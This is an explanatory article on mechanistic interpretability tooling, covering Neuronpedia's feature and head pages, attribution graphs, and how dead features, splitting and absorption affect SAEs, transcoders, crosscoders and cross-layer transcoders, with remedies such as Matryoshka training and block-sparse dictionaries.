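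In June, Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced pages for over 36,000 attention heads in 37 ordinary models. The pages use Anthropic's *headvis* software, which shows the text on which a head is most active, as a dashboard does for a feature. It also shows attention patterns and measures such as how much the head behaves like an induction head. The pages work without a dictionary, but researchers can use one to break a single attention link into pairs of features.

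Neurons, heads and features all have a fixed identity, so a site can give each one a page. Natural language autoencoders, which Neuronpedia added in May 2026, have no list of features to browse. They consist of two language models. One turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from the description. The user sets up a chat, selects a token and reads a description of the activation at that token, though the description may be wrong.

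Neuronpedia did find a use for its SAE pages here. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) took the model that normally describes activations and gave it the vectors of SAE features instead. It wrote reasonable labels for some of them, though they say they do not know why this works. They also tried to score existing labels by turning each one into a vector and comparing it with the feature's own, but almost all of them scored very badly. Comparing the label with the autoencoder's description of the same feature worked better. So far, these experiments support using the autoencoder as an easy source of candidate labels, which still need checking against the text examples.

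Neuronpedia added the Jacobian lens in July 2026. It also works on one prompt at a time, and it lists words for concepts that are active inside a model but that the model has not written. In an example from *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026), a Qwen model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and "spiders" comes first in the list. Researchers fit a separate lens to each model, and the site offered 12 within days of the launch. The interface has no feature pages. Its closest link to older parts of the site is a control that swaps one concept for another, similar to steering with an SAE feature.

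In November 2026, Neuronpedia returned to its original subject, neurons. The index of its blog, *The Residual Stream*, lists a November 9 release with 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations. The release also includes *ICA Lens*, a toolkit by Sida Liu, Feijiang Han and colleagues that uses independent component analysis, a statistical method much older than SAEs. The method looks for directions along which a model's activations are far from a bell curve, for example because they are strong in a few contexts and close to zero in the rest. The neurons and *ICA Lens* both appear in the site's list of releases alongside the SAEs, and the neurons again have written explanations. ICA directions have a positive and a negative end, so they raise the same problem as the neurons of the weight-sparse model.

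### What the examples leave out

People read the strongest examples on a page first, and labels rely heavily on them. Ameisen and colleagues note that weak activations are often polysemantic, so a feature can look clearer on its page than it is in use. Anthropic's early pages partly addressed this by also showing bands of weaker examples. Neuronpedia's format still requires bands but does not specify how many, so a file with only the strongest examples is valid.

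The canvas of an attribution graph does not share this bias, since it can include any active feature, however weak, and pruning depends on influence. Suppose a feature's activation reaches 50 in its strongest examples but only 5 on the prompt, and its fixed connection to a later feature is 0.4. The edge between them has a weight of 5 × 0.4 = 2. A second feature with an activation of 50 on the prompt and a connection of 0.04 has an edge of the same weight. The two look equally important on the canvas, but the first feature's examples come from activations ten times as strong as its activation on the prompt, and its label may not apply at the weaker level.

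The graph therefore inherits the omission through its labels and feature panels. The viewer can reveal the problem by marking the feature's activation on the prompt in the histogram of all its activations, but the file format makes this value optional. Without it, a user can't tell from the feature panel whether the examples are comparable to the prompt. The live test helps because the user can type in variations of the prompt and see what else produces an activation of about 5.

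Weak activations also lose weight when researchers summarize connections over many prompts. Let V be the fixed connection from feature i to feature j, and let aᵢ and aⱼ be their activations. Dunefsky and colleagues averaged the contribution over all tokens, counting it as zero where feature j is inactive:

V × average of (aᵢ where aⱼ > 0, otherwise 0)

Ameisen and colleagues weight each token by the activation of feature j:

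V × average of (aᵢaⱼ) ÷ average of aⱼ

For example, suppose V = 1 and there are two tokens. On one, aᵢ is 1 and aⱼ is 10. On the other, aᵢ is 5 and aⱼ is 1. The first formula gives (1 + 5) ÷ 2 = 3. The second gives 7.5 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.4, because it gives less weight to the token on which feature j barely fires.

For a feature that promotes the names of games, ranking connections this way removed many unrelated features that had large values of V. Ameisen and colleagues caution that the ranking depends heavily on which features fire together, since some connections with a tiny V rank near the top. They also caution that the method handles suppression poorly. The list is cleaner partly because the method gives less weight to the cases that are hardest to interpret.

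A narrow task allows a better solution. Ameisen and colleagues corrected their addition labels using a plot of every two-digit problem, with one number on each axis. Diagonal stripes indicate a feature that depends on the sum, and a regular grid indicates one that depends on the last digits. The plot shows all of a feature's activations on this task, including weak ones. Ordinary text has no complete list of inputs, so it can't be plotted this way.

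Even complete pages would show features one at a time. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence from Kantamneni and colleagues that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead contain separate features for particular combinations of digits. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to transcoder training, which rewards preserving information but not geometry. The interface makes the missing geometry harder to notice, because a list of similar features shows a feature's nearest neighbors but not the curve they all lie on.

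## Whether dead features, splitting and absorption persist

A better interface can't recover a concept that the dictionary has lost or broken up. SAE researchers had already documented three such faults. Dead features never fire. Splitting divides a concept among many narrow features. In absorption, a general feature fails to fire where it should because a more specific feature has taken over its role. Transcoders, crosscoders and CLTs changed what a dictionary reads and predicts, but they are still trained to keep few features active, so we could expect all three faults in them too. The evidence is much better for some faults than for others.

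### Features that never fire

A feature that never fires gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it stays dead. Dead features waste memory, especially in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), where a dead feature in the first layer of a 36-layer model takes up 36 decoder vectors.

SAE researchers developed three main remedies: restarting dead features, the auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues used with TopK, and Anthropic's pre-activation loss. The pre-activation loss acts directly on the features' scores:

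pre-activation loss = λₚ Σ max(θᵢ − zᵢ, 0)‖dᵢ‖

Here zᵢ is the feature's score, θᵢ its threshold, dᵢ its decoder vector and λₚ a very small coefficient. If the threshold is 0.5 and the score is −1.5, the feature contributes 2λₚ‖dᵢ‖ to the loss, and training gradually raises the score towards the threshold.

Without a remedy, the problem can be severe. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% of features dead in some of their SAEs. Published rates for finished dictionaries vary widely:

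| Dictionary | Sparsity mechanism | Dead features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, 1 million features, *Scaling Monosemanticity* | L1 | about 2% |
| SAE, 4 million features, *Scaling Monosemanticity* | L1 | about 35% |
| SAE, 34 million features, *Scaling Monosemanticity* | L1 | about 65% |
| SAE, 16 million features, Gao and colleagues | TopK | 7% |
| Crosscoder, Minder and colleagues | L1 | 7.8% |
| Crosscoder, Kassem and colleagues | BatchTopK | 8% |
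| Delta-Crosscoder, same fine-tuned model | BatchTopK with two limits | 64% |
| CLT, Zhuo and colleagues | TopK | 3.2% |
| CLT, same language model | JumpReLU | 41.2% |

Researchers differ on how much text a feature must stay inactive over before they count it as dead, so small differences in the share of dead features mean little. The large differences are between dictionaries of the same type, even when they are trained on the same language model. The training method therefore seems to matter more than whether the dictionary is an SAE or a successor.

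The evidence for ordinary transcoders is less direct. Paulo and colleagues, who trained without an auxiliary loss, compared how often features fire in SAEs and transcoders and found broadly similar distributions. The transcoders had fewer features that fire very often and more that fire rarely. The researchers considered this a good trade because methods for handling rare features already existed.

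One SAE remedy for dead features carried over to crosscoders but does not suit transcoders. Gao and colleagues initialized each feature's encoder and decoder in the same direction, which left fewer features dead. Minder and colleagues initialized their crosscoders the same way. Transcoders read from one place in the model and write to another, so Paulo and colleagues initialized their decoders at zero instead, and Ameisen and colleagues initialized the encoders and decoders of their cross-layer transcoder separately at random.

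Minder and colleagues also recommend relaxing the limit on active features early in training. For their BatchTopK crosscoder on Llama 3.1 8B, they lowered this limit, k, from 1,000 to 200 over the first 5,000 steps. The higher initial limit lets more features fire and be trained before the limit tightens.

Lindsey and colleagues warn that the pre-activation loss can keep useless features alive, so a low rate of dead features can be misleading. This loss does not include reconstruction error, so it pushes a useless feature towards its threshold as readily as a useful one. The auxiliary loss is a better objective for dead features, because it falls only when they explain part of the remaining reconstruction error.

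For CLTs, Lindsey and colleagues suggest tracking a moving average of how often each feature fires, instead of the time since it last fired. A single accidental activation would reset the time but barely change the average. Neither measure shows whether a feature is useful. A researcher could test that by removing the features that fire least and measuring how much the reconstruction error rises.

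### One concept, many narrow features

Splitting happens because a larger dictionary can reduce its error by giving one concept a separate feature for each context. Suppose a model's MLPs write a vector u whenever the next word should be "during", plus 0.3h in texts about history or 0.3s in texts about science, where h and s have length one and are at right angles to each other and to u. If both kinds of text are equally common, a dictionary could represent this in three ways:

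| Features | What they write | Active per token | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general feature | u + 0.15h + 0.15s | 1 | 0.045 |
| Two narrow features | u + 0.3h, u + 0.3s | 1 | 0 |
| Three separate features | u, 0.3h, 0.3s | 2 | 0 |

A person would probably prefer the third dictionary, which has one feature for "during" and one for each subject. Training favors the second if the dictionary is large enough, because it has no error and needs only one active feature at a time. This argument applies whether the dictionary reconstructs its own input or predicts an MLP's output.

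Ameisen and colleagues tested for splitting in their cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for features that were active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. Every feature they found fired on only some of the prompts, and features were narrower in larger CLTs.

The test covers one word and a dozen prompts, and the general feature could be missing because Claude 3.5 Haiku uses different mechanisms for "during" in different contexts. Ameisen and colleagues accept that each narrow feature may represent something interpretable. The effect of dictionary size is harder to explain by differences in the model's mechanisms, because the language model was the same for every dictionary size. If larger CLTs have narrower features, at least part of the narrowness comes from the CLT.

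A smaller CLT would have more general features but capture less of the model's computation. The researchers usually kept the large CLT and combined related features into supernodes by hand, which takes time and probably loses information. Prompts are also harder to compare, because two prompts that use the same mechanism can activate different features from the same family, which can make their graphs look different.

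Other graphs raise the same uncertainty. In a graph of a model finding a rhyme for "bent", Lindsey and colleagues see features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" alongside features for the rhyme itself. They can't tell whether the model combines several rough rules or the transcoder has split a single one. In a GPT-2 graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", researchers at Goodfire found a CLT feature that fires only when the starting year ends in a number close to 11. They think such narrow features probably result from how sparse transcoders are trained, and suggest studying graphs for prompts with many different years to find the general rule.

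### Curves broken into pieces

Splitting does more damage when a model arranges related concepts along a curve. Suppose a model spaces the last digits 0 to 9 evenly around a circle. Two coordinates can specify any digit, but a dictionary whose activations can't be negative needs four features to represent them (right, left, up and down), with up to two active at a time. Ten features, one for each digit, also represent the digits exactly and need only one active at a time, so the sparsity rule favors them.

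The feature activations then no longer show which digits are close together. The directions for 3 and 4 have a cosine similarity of 0.81, and those for 3 and 8 point in opposite directions, but neither pair shares an active feature. Only the arrangement of the ten decoder vectors still shows the circle, and a researcher has to know to look for it there.

Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures in this way. In their example, attribution graphs show lookup-table features for particular combinations of digits instead of the number helix. A complete table for adding last digits has 100 entries, or 55 if the order of the numbers doesn't matter. The dictionary can give the right output for every entry without representing the rule that connects them.

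However, the lookup features may not be entirely an artifact. Ameisen and colleagues point out that several rules in their graphs match those found earlier by Nikankin and colleagues, who described addition in language models as a "bag of heuristics". A model might use a helix to represent numbers and also have units that respond to particular ranges or digits. A graph for 57 + 39 can't settle this, because it doesn't show how the model adds in general.

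A theorem by Lubana and colleagues links this loss of geometry to having too few active features. Raising L0 could therefore help, though it would add nodes to the graph.

Another option is to build the dictionary from groups of directions instead of single directions. The block-sparse featurizer, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2026, switches each group, or block, on and off as a unit. One block can then represent a circle, and the activations inside the block give the position on the circle. Jerpelea and Ananthram turned to blocks after trying, with little success, to recover curves from crosscoders and Matryoshka SAEs that they had already trained.

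They tested the method on artificial data with 64 straight features and 64 curved ones, including circles, helices and spirals. Each example contained four of these features. The table shows how well each method recovered a feature on average, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Method | Features occur independently | Some features tend to occur together |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single features | 0.36 | 0.36 |
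| SAE, features grouped after training | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Blocks kept the curves together better, but some curves still split, usually between two blocks. This happened even when the dictionary had exactly as many blocks as true features, so spare capacity was not the cause. Over ten training runs from different random starts, every feature fitted into a single block at least once. A single block could therefore represent any of the curves, but training did not reliably fit each curve into one block.

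Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the splitting with a new rule that selects blocks from strongest to weakest, skipping any whose directions overlap too much with those of a block already selected. This raised the share of well-recovered curved features from 77% to 90%. On real image models, however, their block-sparse featurizers still split most features across several blocks. Their block crosscoder for such models had only one dead block out of 8,192, so a dictionary can nearly eliminate dead features without solving splitting.

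### General features with exceptions

Absorption leaves a gap in a feature that otherwise looks clear. Ameisen and colleagues describe the result as something like a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". Someone reading the feature's strongest examples would see only cities and probably label it "U.S. cities".

The standard test case is the first letter of a word. Suppose a model represents "starts with L" and the word "lion" by orthogonal unit vectors g and s, respectively. The activation is g on "lamp" and g + s on "lion". A sensible dictionary has one feature that writes g and another that writes s, and both fire on "lion".

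The dictionary can reduce the number of active features on "lion" from two to one, and still reconstruct perfectly, by making the second feature write g + s and switching the first one off. The encoder can switch it off by reading the direction g − s, which gives the first feature a score of 1 on "lamp" and 1 − 1 = 0 on "lion". An L1 penalty also favors this solution, because g + s has a length of 1.41, while g and s written separately have a total length of 2. A CLT's shortcuts reduce the penalty in the same way, by putting two outputs in one decoder.

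David Chanin and colleagues described absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and found it in hundreds of SAEs. They concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity was not enough to remove it. The public test suite SAEBench includes a version of their measure. The test first trains a simple classifier to read a word's first letter from the model's activations, which shows that the information is present. It then looks for words on which the general letter feature fails to fire and a more specific feature supplies the information instead.

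Paulo and colleagues ran this test on SAEs and transcoders. The table gives their average scores across the tested layers, and lower scores mean less absorption.

| Model | Layers tested | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6 | 32.0 | 48.8 | 40.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 45.1 | Not tested | 46.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4 | 30.0 | Not tested | 31.4 |

The scores behind these averages vary widely between layers. In the first layer of Llama, the SAE scored 80.7 and the skip transcoder 4.7, but in layer 14 the SAE scored 0.1 and the skip transcoder 52.0. Skip transcoders scored lower than SAEs in only 7 of the 18 layers, and many of the scores have an uncertainty of about 20 points.

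The paper's list of contributions says that transcoders do better than SAEs on absorption, but its discussion says they can show it just as much. The scores fit the discussion better. The researchers say they expected no improvement because a transcoder changes the training target without making training any better at finding features.

For crosscoders and CLTs, the argument that absorption persists relies on the shared objective. Ameisen and colleagues list absorption among the known problems but don't measure how often it occurs in their CLTs. Minder and colleagues test their crosscoders for a different fault, false model-specific features. The "lion" example applies to both kinds of dictionary, since a feature with several decoder vectors can combine two concepts in each vector. This makes absorption likely but doesn't show how common it is.

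Absorption could be especially misleading in an attribution graph. Suppose a model uses the first letter of a word to build an acronym. For "lamp", the graph would show a "starts with L" feature leading to the output. For "lion", that feature would be inactive and so missing from the graph, which would show a "lion" feature leading to the output instead. A researcher could conclude that the model had memorized what to do with "lion", although it treats both words the same way.

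### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka training, named after the Russian nesting dolls, is the best-known remedy for absorption. It requires the beginning of the feature list to work as a smaller dictionary on its own. With nested sizes m₁, m₂ and so on, the reconstruction loss is

L = ‖x − x̂(first m₁ features)‖² + ‖x − x̂(first m₂ features)‖² + …

A small dictionary has too few features to give every word its own, so the first features have to be general and keep firing even when a more specific feature is available. In the "lion" example, suppose the smaller dictionary contains only the "starts with L" feature and the larger one contains both features, with a penalty of 0.4 for each active feature in the larger dictionary.

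| Solution on "lion" | Error of the smaller dictionary | Error of the larger dictionary | Charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features fire | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| The "lion" feature absorbs the letter | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

Without the smaller dictionary's error, the totals would be 0.8 and 0.4, so absorption would have the lower loss. With that error included, absorption has the lower loss only if the sparsity penalty is above 1. The nested loss can introduce a smaller fault, however. When the first feature has to reconstruct "lion" alone, it can lower the average error by including a little of s, so a general feature may pick up traces of its most common special cases.

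Bussmann and colleagues reported in 2025 that Matryoshka SAEs showed less absorption than ordinary SAEs but reconstructed activations slightly less accurately. Google DeepMind (2025) says the technique helps SAEs detect more useful concepts.

The benefit of Matryoshka training is less certain for successors. In August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues said it was an open question whether Matryoshka CLTs would have more interpretable features and graphs. Google DeepMind later used the technique throughout Gemma Scope 2, so comparing those dictionaries can't show how much it helped. Someone would have to train the same transcoder or CLT with and without the nested loss and test both for absorption.

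Korznikov and colleagues trained Matryoshka versions of an SAE and a transcoder on their model with known units, three times each. The transcoder did better than the SAE on every measure, as it had with other sparsity mechanisms, so the Matryoshka technique is compatible with a transcoder's advantage. The experiment did not test for absorption.

### The negative results of March 2025

These faults would matter less if SAE features were still useful for practical tasks. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of this. The researchers built detectors of harmful intent in user prompts and checked whether they still worked on types of prompt absent from the training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations, was nearly perfect. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A classifier using about 20 features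 fitted the training data and worked on similar prompts, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new types.

Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority but continued to use SAEs as one tool among others. Splitting and absorption could explain part of the result, because a classifier with few features will miss prompts on which a general "harmful request" feature fails to activate. The linear probe avoids this problem because it can use any direction in the activations.

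Fully repeating the test on successors would mean comparing their features with linear probes on new types of prompt. Two months earlier, Paulo and colleagues had made a narrower comparison of skip transcoders with SAEs, using SAEBench classification tasks such as detecting sentiment or language from a few features. Skip transcoders did better in nine of the 16 layers with results for both, and the difference was never more than 6.2 percentage points. The comparison did not include linear probes. If transcoders are only about as good as SAEs at this, they seem unlikely to outperform linear probes, but that is an inference from different tasks.

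Other SAE tests are hard to apply to transcoders. Paulo and colleagues could not adapt SAEBench's tests for removing knowledge or concepts from a model, because these require the dictionary to contain all the information at a position in the residual stream, and a transcoder contains only the information needed to predict one MLP's output.

The negative results also provide little evidence about the main use of attribution graphs. Researchers need labeled examples of a concept they already have in mind to train a linear probe, but a graph can point them to possible mechanisms they had not thought to look for. Lindsey and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary. In August 2025, they still listed good practical tests of understanding as an open problem. One idea is to give a model secret knowledge and measure how well different tools help researchers find it.

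### Repairing the dictionary or replacing it

One reading of this evidence is that any flat list of sparse features will have these faults. Ameisen and colleagues come close to this view when they call SAEs and transcoders a "flat" instrument and argue that interpretability probably needs a hierarchy where general and specific features can coexist. Lubana and colleagues go further, drawing a parallel with neuroscience, where researchers who found curved structures in brain recordings argued against describing brain activity as a set of independent features and moved to more structured methods.

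Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each activation into a part that earlier tokens predict and a new part that they don't. Only the new part has to be sparse, so context that changes slowly no longer competes for the same few active features. In their experiments, the predictable part tracked the events in a story and handled garden-path sentences, which readers misparse at first. The method decomposes activations, as an SAE does, so it would have to be extended to imitate an MLP before it could replace a transcoder.

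On the second reading, better training can reduce the faults without abandoning sparse dictionaries. The clearest evidence is that only a few percent of features are dead in the best SAEs, crosscoders and CLTs. Matryoshka SAEs also reduce absorption. The experiment by Korznikov and colleagues shows that some failures come from training rather than from the form of the dictionary. Every MLP output in their model is a sparse sum of known vectors, so an SAE could have represented it exactly. The trained SAE still did not find those vectors.

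Splitting is the hardest case for this second reading. Larger dictionaries reconstruct more of the model, but their features are narrower. Nested or block-based dictionaries have so far reduced the problem but not removed it.

Parameter decomposition avoids the trade-off between dictionary size and detail by leaving out the dictionary. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced an early version in January 2025. Instead of training a second network to imitate a model's activations, they divide the model's own weights into components:

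W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

The weight components must add up to the original weights, each should be as simple as possible, and only a few should be necessary on any one input. The first condition makes some kinds of splitting harder. A dictionary can contain two narrow copies of a feature, each with the full decoder vector, because only one fires at a time. Two full copies of a weight component would add up to twice that component, so the decomposition could not include both.

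The method still favors using few components on each input, so it may still be prone to absorption. A component for "lion" could in principle do part of what a component for words that start with L should do, as long as the remaining weights still add up correctly. The researchers recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models but said that scaling the method to larger models was a challenge. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues likewise wrote that such decompositions had shown initial success only at small scale. Their own CLTs, despite all the faults described here, already worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku.
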